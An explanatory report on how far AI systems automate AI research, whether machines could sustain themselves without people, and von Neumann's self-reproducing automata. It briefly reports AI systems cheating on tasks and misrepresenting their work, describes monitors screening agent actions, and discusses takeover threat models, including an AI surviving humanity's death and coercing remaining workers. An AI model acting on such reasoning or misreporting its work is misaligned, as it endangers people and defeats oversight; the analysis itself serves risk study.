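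Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. In one case, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and within about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

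In the test where Claude speeds up the training of a small AI model, people write the starting code, choose the goal and set the checks that the faster code must pass. Claude then repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The speed-up it achieved rose from about 3 times to 52 times in a year, which shows rapid progress at this kind of search. Anthropic warns against treating the figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

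In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose hypotheses, design experiments and share their findings. The score measured where the strong model's performance fell between what the weak supervisor achieved alone (0 per cent) and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers (100 per cent). Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 worth of computing.

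The comparison shows that the agents could keep making progress for a long time, at least on a problem with a clear score. It doesn't show that an hour of their work was better than an hour of a person's, because they worked about ten times as many hours as two people with 40-hour weeks. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell, so it is unclear how much the method would help to build a successor.

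Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that carried out a whole research project, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing a paper. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. They also report that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

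### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic considers judgement the main thing people still contribute, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To test part of this, the company found 129 moments in research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session had ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the human's.

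The company selected moments when the human had made a poor choice. At those moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the human 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the human's next step had been strong, the models beat the human only about 20 per cent of the time.

If the 20 per cent figure holds for Mythos Preview, letting it make every decision would correct many human mistakes but also replace many good choices with worse ones. The net effect depends on how often researchers choose badly, which the test doesn't measure. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that someone has already decided to carry out, which is quite different from deciding what a laboratory should work on next year.

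Favaro and Clark reply that few advances in AI depend on a single brilliant idea. Inventions such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, were years apart, and most of the progress between them came from making systems larger and fixing what broke. Machines that did only this kind of work could still bring a lot of progress. But they might run out of ways to improve the current approach, and would then need a new idea from someone.

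### What does 26 per cent mean?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI could automate it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human help.

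Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at level 5, so by Anthropic's own account people still had a part in all of it.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much AI had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI rate AI's contribution, and that no standard method exists for comparing its figures with those of other laboratories.

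Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, research may not be going much faster. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, while people spend time supervising the tasks it leads. The rise within six months is more informative than the level because it suggests people are quickly moving from directing each step to checking the result.

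Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a human. These checks are meant to catch dangerous behaviour, not to assess research quality. They still show how human approval could remain without slowing a laboratory much, though people see almost none of what the agents do.

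### From faster work to faster research

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 survey of 130 people, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical, and its author says he would "radically shorten" his forecasts for advanced AI if the claim were true.

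Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that AI could write 90 per cent of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have thought worth writing. Anthropic's examples of such extra work include long-postponed repairs and tools for exploring data. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but without Claude the company might never have done the work.

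Estimates also differ on how much faster progress would be if researchers really did work several times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. The Redwood Research author thinks this is much too pessimistic, and guesses that progress would double if everyone's work went about five times as fast. A fourfold gain would be nearly enough by his estimate, but only a tenth of the gain needed by Anthropic's.

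Anthropic's later statements are consistent with a modest speed-up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise concludes that researchers have become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research nevertheless expects faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI has become more useful to researchers.

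This is some evidence for Clark's prosaic version, in which people stay in the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the speed-up compounds. Chan and colleagues say the gains haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' work, so the agreement between the two groups adds little independent support. Changing one input can also reverse Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of 9 per cent with 15 per cent.

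### What researchers expect, and what outsiders can see

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI would first speed up researchers' work, then handle parts of projects while people kept control of the overall direction, and eventually carry out whole research cycles on its own. One professor predicted that humans would then become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

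The participants disagreed about what would happen after that, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. We can't infer from this what AI researchers in general think, because the authors found many of the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement, workshops on related subjects or recommendations from other participants. People who consider the idea absurd were less likely to be invited and had less reason to accept.

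The interviews are also a year old, and companies have since automated much of the work that participants described as future steps. Chan and colleagues now say that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they think full automation within the next few years is a possibility to take seriously. The mid-2028 extrapolation assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every three months, and a long task does not necessarily require good judgement about what to study.

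Half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that evidence on automated AI research already depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Adequacy, the point at which machines could barely manage the research alone, could be especially hard to detect. The only sure test would be to remove the people and see whether progress continued, and Cotra expects that no company would bother to try this at that point.

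## What would machines need in order to outlast people?

Cotra's test for an AI laboratory is whether the work would continue if the people left. The same test applies to everything else that machines depend on. To last for centuries, a population of machines would need durable parts, a lasting source of energy, and ways to detect and repair faults. It would also have to make its own spare parts and eventually run every mine and factory that supplies them.

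### Parts that last

Durable parts alone don't make a complicated machine last long. Suppose a robot has 100 essential parts, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving any given year. The robot has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 37 per cent chance of surviving ten. Its chance of surviving a century is about one in 22,000, even if the parts don't weaken with age, as real joints and batteries do.

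Makers of industrial robots claim that their machines average 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, according to Sickler's *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (2019). Some promise up to 43 years of work on that basis. Sickler doubts such claims, and notes that most of these companies are bringing out software to warn customers of breakdowns. Even if the 100,000-hour figure is right, a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would have a failure about every four days.

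Voyager 1, a space probe that NASA launched in 1977, has excellent parts and its own power supply. Nobody has touched it for 49 years, and it still sends measurements from interstellar space. Its generators turn heat from decaying plutonium into electricity, and their output falls by about 4 watts a year as the plutonium runs down (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*, 2026). In April 2026 engineers turned off another science instrument to save power, leaving two of the original ten running (Fox News, *NASA shuts off Voyager 1 instrument to save power*). In September they gained more time by replacing three devices with lower-power alternatives. They had to swap all three at once because the devices also help keep the probe warm.

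Voyager can detect some faults by itself. In October 2026 it missed two scheduled contacts, and its signal returned before engineers had sent any commands. They found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the onboard computers had automatically switched to the backups. After such a swap, the computers put the probe into a stable state and pause its normal work so that engineers can find out what went wrong. With no engineers left on Earth, a probe in that state could wait for instructions until its power ran out.

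Automatic protection can also cause trouble. Voyager's power dropped unexpectedly during a routine roll in February, and engineers feared that a further drop would make the probe shut down components on its own. Recovering from such a shutdown can be slow and risky, so they turned off an instrument before it could happen.

Voyager needs no deliveries from Earth, but it does need people's judgement. Engineers in California devised its recent power savings, and without those engineers it would eventually stop working, though it would keep coasting through space for a very long time. It also hasn't improved with age, and can do less now than it could in 1977.

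### When would the power go off?

AI systems on Earth get their electricity from a grid that people run. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone within the same second, as in a scenario of Yudkowsky's, would also destroy itself. Power plants need staff, and people make the replacements for the countless grid parts that can break. The chips that AI systems run on last about five to seven years.

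The electricity would probably fail long before the chips did. A gas-fired power station stops when its gas stops arriving. A dam or a solar farm needs no fuel, but if a storm brought down the power line, nobody would repair it. Neither AI Impacts nor Cotra estimates how long a grid would run unattended. An average for the whole grid might not be very useful anyway, because a surviving AI would need only one working data centre and one working power source.

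A reader of the AI Impacts article objects that it lists obstacles without imagining how an AI that wanted to survive would try to get round them, so it misses obvious partial solutions. For example, a data centre with 60,000 chips could run 10,000 and keep the rest as spares. If each chip lasted six years in use and the spares didn't deteriorate in storage, the supply would last 36 years. But a single failed transformer or cooling pump could still shut down the building.

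Cotra is less certain than either of them. She thinks AI systems that had never maintained a power grid might struggle to build and deploy robots quickly enough, but she allows that they might find a creative solution. Neither side offers much evidence about how long they would have, which is an engineering question.

### Repair and spare parts

After a machine finds a fault, that machine or another one has to fix it. The Walker S2, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company UBTech, can change its own battery. But Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that a person has to change the robot's hands or tools when it moves to a different task.

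*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University that can replace a piece of their own bodies. Each module is a bar 28 centimetres long that can stretch to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. Six bars can join into a tetrahedron, which moves by crawling or toppling over. If it picks up a seventh bar and uses it as a walking stick, its speed down a gentle slope rises from roughly 11 to 18 centimetres a minute.

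In the repair experiment, the robot had to discard the bar it used as a walking stick, as if the bar's battery had died. It latched on to a fresh bar, and the old one detached and rolled down the slope. The robot then toppled twice to get into position, picked up the replacement and was walking again after a little over six minutes.

Wyder and colleagues call this process robot metabolism. Their definition excludes help from outside machinery, though robots made of the same modules may help one another. The robots can take in only energy and more modules.

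The definition allows human control. An operator at a keyboard steered the robots in all the physical experiments, sometimes by starting a programmed movement. No tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulated runs with random movements. One real robot could help loose bars form another tetrahedron, but this worked in only three of ten attempts after the last change to the set-up. The experiments show that a robot's body can allow self-repair, but not that a robot can decide what to repair. The robots also cannot make new bars, which cost more than $200 each in materials.

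If humans disappeared, a group of self-repairing robots would fail when it ran out of spare parts. Suppose there are 1,000 robots that wear out after five years, and a warehouse holds enough parts for another 1,000. Those parts would keep the group running for five more years. The robots could also take parts from one another. If half the parts in each worn-out robot still worked, 1,000 robots could become 500, then 250, and about one after ten rounds. At five years per round, the group would last 50 years.

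Robots that assemble other robots would still depend on parts from elsewhere. In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. Assembly is one of the last steps in making a robot. It requires motors, batteries and chips, which in turn require machines to make them.

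### From quartz to power plants

Cotra's January 2026 definition of self-sufficient AI includes this complete chain. She defines it as an AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. By "indefinitely" she means until it reaches hard physical limits, which might be those of the Earth or, if space travel is possible, much further away.

Maintenance would only keep the AI systems running. To multiply, they might first make their code more efficient or train smaller versions of themselves, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Software changes would eventually stop making room for more copies, and the systems would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and use lithography machines to make the wafers into chips. They would also have to build data centres to house the chips and power plants to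 supply the electricity.

Over longer periods, machines would also face exhausted mines, heat and pollution from industry, and geomagnetic storms that could damage the power supply. Cotra thinks that growth over many orders of magnitude would require new science, and might end with microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Machines could outlast people without this growth, but even a population that stayed the same size would have to replace every chip, robot and power line that wore out.

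Whether AI meets the definition of self-sufficient depends on what companies have built as well as on what the AI can do. Imagine two worlds with identical AI systems that know how to run a power plant. In one, millions of robots already work in mines and power plants. In the other, people do this work because they prefer it that way. Only the first world has self-sufficient AI, because its systems could carry on if a plague killed everyone, while those in the second might lose power before they had built enough robots.

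Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate once AI can do all of their work, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, partly because earlier AI systems would already have automated much of the industry. People who think companies would leave the work to humans disagree with her about the future. She wants the forecast to make that disagreement clear, and she thinks "artificial general intelligence" is too vague a term to do so.

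Cotra also chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. AI Impacts agrees and adds that an AI couldn't be confident of running its supply chain without trying it first. People would notice such a trial much more easily than hidden intentions. There might still be no clear date when AI became self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

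### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when a self-sufficient AI population might exist. Cotra thinks there might be one within five years of her article, and that it is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

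Lee has written about robots for years and thinks they always take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship is much bigger now, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of engineering work, maintenance and low profit margins.

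He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. His median forecast therefore leaves 30 to 40 years for developing the first such robot and overcoming any other obstacles. The disagreement is mainly about how far away a good enough robot is. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, in which case better AI could make existing robots useful fairly suddenly.

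### Hands and touch

For Lee, the human hand is the clearest example of a body part that robots lack. It moves precisely in many directions and has a great many touch sensors. Dancing is easier for a robot than picking up an object without crushing it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues for this view in detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He reports that a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she needed about four times as long, although she could still see and feel the forces in her muscles.

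Brooks argues that robots can't learn this skill just by watching videos of people's hands, which is how Tesla and Figure AI were training their humanoids when he wrote in September 2025. AI learned speech, images and language from data that engineers already knew how to record and prepare, but they have no comparable way to record touch and play it back. He also says that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Brooks has a competing company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but he has also sold thousands of robots to factories.

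Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions the common reply that robot hands might use infrared and other extra sensors, much as self-driving cars use radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Cotra wants to know whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the problem may be cost, which tends to fall as production grows.

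Later evidence gives Cotra some support. The Hindustan Times article says that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. It also reports that OpenAI's Astra, a model not designed for robots, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. In *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times, half a dozen executives and researchers blamed the robots' limited usefulness on a lack of intelligence rather than on hardware, though some of them sell hardware. At a Chinese training centre, a novice trainer steering a robot by remote control might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer might get one in 50.

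A hand that works well in a demonstration may still be too fragile for industry, so Brooks's point about durability is still valid. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after someone had redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

### Reliability and the cost of repair

Lee's other main objection is that robots break down. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will find it worth using. A simpler machine can often do 90 per cent of a job more cheaply, with a person to carry the parts to it. Lee expects people and robots to go on sharing work this way for a long time.

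Humanoids have now worked in several factories, mostly at lifting parts and putting them down.

| Trial | Amount of work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | 2 robots, 1,250 hours over 11 months | More than 90,000 parts loaded; the forearm failed most often |
| Leju Robotics' Kuavo in a Chinese bearing factory | About a dozen robots, around 1,000 hours in a year | Success rate above 98 per cent; 35–40 seconds per load, against about 15 for a skilled worker |
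| AgiBot's G2 on a Chinese electronics line | 140 hours without a break | Success rate of 99.9 per cent |

The BMW figures come from Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). Figure AI's targets included 99 per cent accuracy in each shift and no human interventions, but the company didn't publish how often it met them. The 1,250 hours are fewer than one full-time employee works in a year. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes the bearing factory, where the robots at first couldn't hold the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice.

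IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports the most impressive result, from AgiBot. But the line handles 310 units an hour, according to IIoT World, so a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means about one failed operation every three hours. Staff can deal with these failures, but a factory without people would need another robot to do so, and something to help that robot when it got stuck.

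Small failure rates also cost a lot. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* calculates that a factory with 99 per cent reliability loses about five hours a month, and a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Companies therefore have a strong reason to improve reliability, as Cotra would expect, but also a reason to keep people nearby in the meantime, as Lee would expect.

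Lee uses self-driving cars to warn that the improvement might take a long time. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software could handle 99 per cent of cases, and it was very hard to predict when that would become 99.99 per cent. *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), from Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, adds that the best robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most. Rebuilding an engine takes hours, and a robot would have to remember what it had already done. Repairing other robots would often be this kind of work.

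### How quickly could robots multiply?

Cotra asks Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if robot bodies were as good as human ones and production doubled every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts to grow, but he does not agree that this solves the repair problem.

Production is growing at least that fast, though estimates differ. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, as Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reported. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body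 claimed more than 40,000 from China alone.

Smart Analytics Global expects production of about 60,000 robots in all of 2026 and half a million a year by 2030, which would mean doubling about every 16 months. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million in 2030, cited by Reuters, would mean doubling about every 11 months. The table starts with 60,000 robots in 2026 and shows when the total ever built would reach a given size.

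| Robots ever built | Production doubles every 12 months | Production doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2032 | 2033 |
| 100 million | 2036 | 2039 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2043 |

If these trends continued, the world would have millions of humanoids within Cotra's ten years and perhaps Lee's 100 million soon afterwards. Lee responds that the robots built won't necessarily work. On the faster trend, factories would make about 61 million robots in 2036. If each broke down permanently after a week, only about 1.2 million would be working at any one time.

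Lee says that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have at least tripled in a year, and the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025. This appears to support Cotra, but Reuters found that subsidies and government purchases support much of the Chinese market. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60 per cent of shipments go to entertainment, performances, data production and research, and only 18 per cent, or about 4,000 robots in six months, to manufacturing and logistics. Smart Analytics Global says that over 70 per cent go to industrial and commercial uses, but that figure may include robots rented out for dance performances. The growth would be much stronger evidence against Lee's view if factories were buying most of the robots with their own money.

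### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this knowledge is not in any textbook. AI Impacts makes the same argument and adds that other organisations have found such expertise hard to copy.

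Cotra has two replies. Companies will train AI systems on this work while the experts are still there, because automating it is profitable. AI systems may also become good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questions how profitable a chip factory without people would be. It would save thousands of salaries, but it might not make chips much faster, and he supposes that machines already do most of the routine work inside. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips is straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that the unwritten knowledge is what makes them hard to build elsewhere.

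Lee's example assumes that the experts vanish before anyone has learned their jobs. If AI systems were already running the factories, as Cotra's definition requires, the knowledge would not disappear with the people. The disagreement is therefore over whether companies will get that far within ten years, and the difficulty may lie outside the chip factories. Collier points out that an AI population would also depend on thousands of components whose production nobody has much reason to automate. For example, only two people at a small firm might know how to make a special seal for a vacuum pump. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs, much as language models learned to write essays, code and answer questions at around the same time. If they don't, the lack of a seal could eventually stop a factory that can otherwise run without people.

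### How many people would still be needed?

Before AI can do without people entirely, it might need only a few. Cotra describes an AI population that uses its knowledge to direct unskilled workers in physical tasks, speaking to them through earpieces and watching through cameras on their heads. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, although he hopes people wouldn't tolerate it.

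Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but finds it plausible that an AI civilisation could later have millions of robots and only thousands of humans. Lee thinks it would need far more people, because someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and be present at a particular mine in Chile.

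Suppose 50 million people do the necessary work today. If robots take over 99 per cent of it, 500,000 people are still needed, and robots would have to do 99.99 per cent to reduce that to 5,000. Lee's point about the mine makes the number harder to reduce. If the work is spread over 100,000 places and each needs one person for rare problems, the AI needs 100,000 people, however little each does. They could travel between sites, but then some breakdowns would have to wait.

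Cotra would like someone to map the whole industry and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. An AI that needed only a few thousand people might coerce them or find enough willing helpers. Tens of millions of people spread around the world, including the experts chip factories depend on, would be much harder to control.

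## Can machines multiply and evolve without designing better successors?

Robots that ran every mine and factory they depend on could multiply as well as maintain their numbers, and over many generations they might change. Neither requires the ability to design a better machine.

If robots build new robots from old drawings and copy the drawings perfectly, the last robots will be identical to the first. If they sometimes make mistakes, a lucky mistake might produce a robot that lasts longer and builds more robots, which would inherit the altered drawings. A robot would be designing its successor only if it changed the drawings on purpose, for example by working out why the elbow joint wears out and drawing a better one.

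### Machines that breed

The idea of evolving machines is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) begins its history with the English writer Samuel Butler, who read *On the Origin of Species* in New Zealand. In 1863 he published a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" in a local newspaper. He wrote that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, and that people were creating their own successors. He thought the machines would probably treat people kindly as long as they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them.

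In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler argued that machines already reproduced as a group. Hardly any machine copies itself, but nearly all machines are made by other machines. Flowers need bees to reproduce, so he thought a machine that needed help could still count as reproducing. Butler's machines improved because the market encouraged people to put enormous effort into breeding them.

In a talk in about 1867, Alfred Marshall, who later became a famous economist, described a robot that might make others like itself. Its descendants would differ slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep going longest. The machines would therefore improve without a breeder, a process Marshall recognized as natural selection.

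Some later stories are about robots that can work but cannot reproduce. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but only the humans have the formula for the living material. When the robots surround the factory, the formula is the humans' only bargaining power, because the robots will die out without it. In Joseph Kelleam's *Rust* (1939), robots outlive humanity and try to build more of their kind before they corrode, but fail.

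In 1929, the scientist J. D. Bernal described hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each home to 20,000 or 30,000 people. He thought a globe that only kept life going indefinitely would be little more than a smaller Earth, and he cared more about globes growing and building other globes. These would diverge and compete for sunlight and asteroid material, until some group left the solar system. People would still live in the globes and influence how they developed.

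The writers closest to the modern idea of a singularity imagined machines that could design their own offspring. Taylor and Dorin find this in stories by S. Fowler Wright (1929), John W. Campbell (1932) and Philip K. Dick (1953), and say these writers saw self-design as a way to speed up machine evolution. A character in Campbell's story says that living flesh needs thousands of years for one step, while machines leap ahead overnight. In a 1935 story, Campbell described a machine whose task was to make better versions of itself, thirty years before Good's argument about an intelligence explosion.

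In 2018 Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines. Their assessment is now out of date because AI systems have improved the code for training other AI systems, though people still took part in that work.

### How von Neumann's automaton copies itself

None of these writers showed that a machine could build another as complicated as itself, and there was a plausible argument that it couldn't. Von Neumann explained the argument in 1948 in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to follow that description. The builder would then have to be more complicated than whatever it built, and each generation would be simpler than the one before. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods some have become more complicated.

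NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) records another common objection. A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must also describe itself, and so on without end.

Von Neumann answered both objections with an imaginary automaton, which floats among an unlimited supply of parts. About a dozen kinds of part are enough, including rigid bars, artificial muscles, and devices that join or cut. In a lecture in 1949, von Neumann gave the automaton these components:

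- A, a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it;
- B, a copier, which can copy any description;
- C, a controller, which turns A and B on at the right times;
- a description of A, B and C, in the form of a chain of parts that works like a punched tape.

The automaton then reproduces as follows:

1. C starts B, which uses up the description and produces two copies of it.
2. C starts A, which uses up one copy while it builds a new A, B and C.
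3. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and sets it loose.

The new machine can do the same, but the parent can't because it has no description left, so there is still only one machine that can reproduce. Von Neumann's editor points out that the parent could keep a description if B made three copies instead of two. One automaton would then become two, and the population could grow.

The tape describes only A, B and C, not itself, so it doesn't require an endless series of descriptions. B copies the tape without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can copy a recipe without following it.

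### Why the copies can inherit changes

Suppose the automaton also has a drill, and the tape describes the drill along with A, B and C. The effect of a random change then depends on where it happens.

| Place of the change | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| The parent's own constructor, copier or controller | The parent cannot reproduce properly |
| The tape, where it describes A, B or C | The offspring cannot reproduce |
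| The tape, where it describes the drill | The offspring has a different drill and passes it on |

A change to the drill's description on the tape can spread because the automaton uses the tape twice. A reads the altered tape and builds the altered drill. B copies the altered tape, so the offspring can build the same drill for its own descendants. Without that copy, the offspring would have the new drill but couldn't pass it on. If the parent bends its drill while working, its offspring still get a straight one, because A builds from the tape rather than copying the parent.

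A machine could also reproduce by examining its own body, but it might then pass on damage such as a bent drill. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter of a book by Taylor and Dorin, describes a more useful version, in which a parent copies everything its control system has learned into its offspring. Genes don't carry what an animal learns during its life, so machines might improve in ways that animals can't. But some researchers doubt that machines could inspect themselves reliably enough to reproduce this way.

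Von Neumann thought that most random changes would be fatal. Engineers who didn't want their machines to evolve could also make changes extremely rare. In the discussion after his 1948 paper, von Neumann imagined a machine that makes one error in ten billion operations, or about 100 errors in a job of a trillion operations. If three such machines do the job together and follow the majority result at every step, the chance of a wrong final result is about one in 33 million. Robots that copied their drawings this way might have the same drawings after a thousand years. The calculation assumes that the three machines fail independently, and following the majority would not protect against a flaw they share.

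### Building a better machine without inventing one

Von Neumann believed that machines below a certain threshold of complexity, probably millions of parts, could build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that threshold, the process could become "explosive", with each machine building others more complex and more capable than itself.

Von Neumann's constructor can build a machine far more complicated than itself if it gets a sufficiently complicated description. Unlike an intelligence explosion, this doesn't require the automaton to be intelligent. Von Neumann said in 1948 that the greater complexity of the product would show up in the size of the instructions. His result removes a supposed obstacle to machines that build better machines, but it doesn't explain where the better design would come from. A person could write it, a random error could produce it, or another machine could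 work it out.

Von Neumann treated self-reproduction as a separate question from evolution, which he framed as whether machines that build machines could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He thought a proper answer required a clearer definition of efficiency, and he died in 1957 with the manuscript unfinished. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, credits him with showing how inherited changes could make the machines' abilities more complex. He showed that this was possible but not that it was likely, and Taylor and Dorin see little evidence that his particular design could evolve much further.

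### More machines, no more ability

If every machine builds one copy of itself a year and none wears out, one machine becomes 1,024 in ten years. Together they can dig 1,024 times as much ore as the first machine could alone. But if the first machine couldn't design a better drill, no single copy can either, since they all have the same abilities. A large group can sometimes solve a problem that one member can't, by dividing up the work or trying more possibilities. That gain comes from numbers and organization, and it doesn't make the next generation better at design.

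Adding random changes may not help much either. Nils Aall Barricelli tested this in some of the first experiments on artificial evolution. He started on graph paper, with whole numbers in a row of squares. At each step a number was copied as many squares away as its value, so a 3 produced another 3 three squares along. When two numbers would have landed in the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The numbers adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli concluded that they would never become more complex than "plain numbers".

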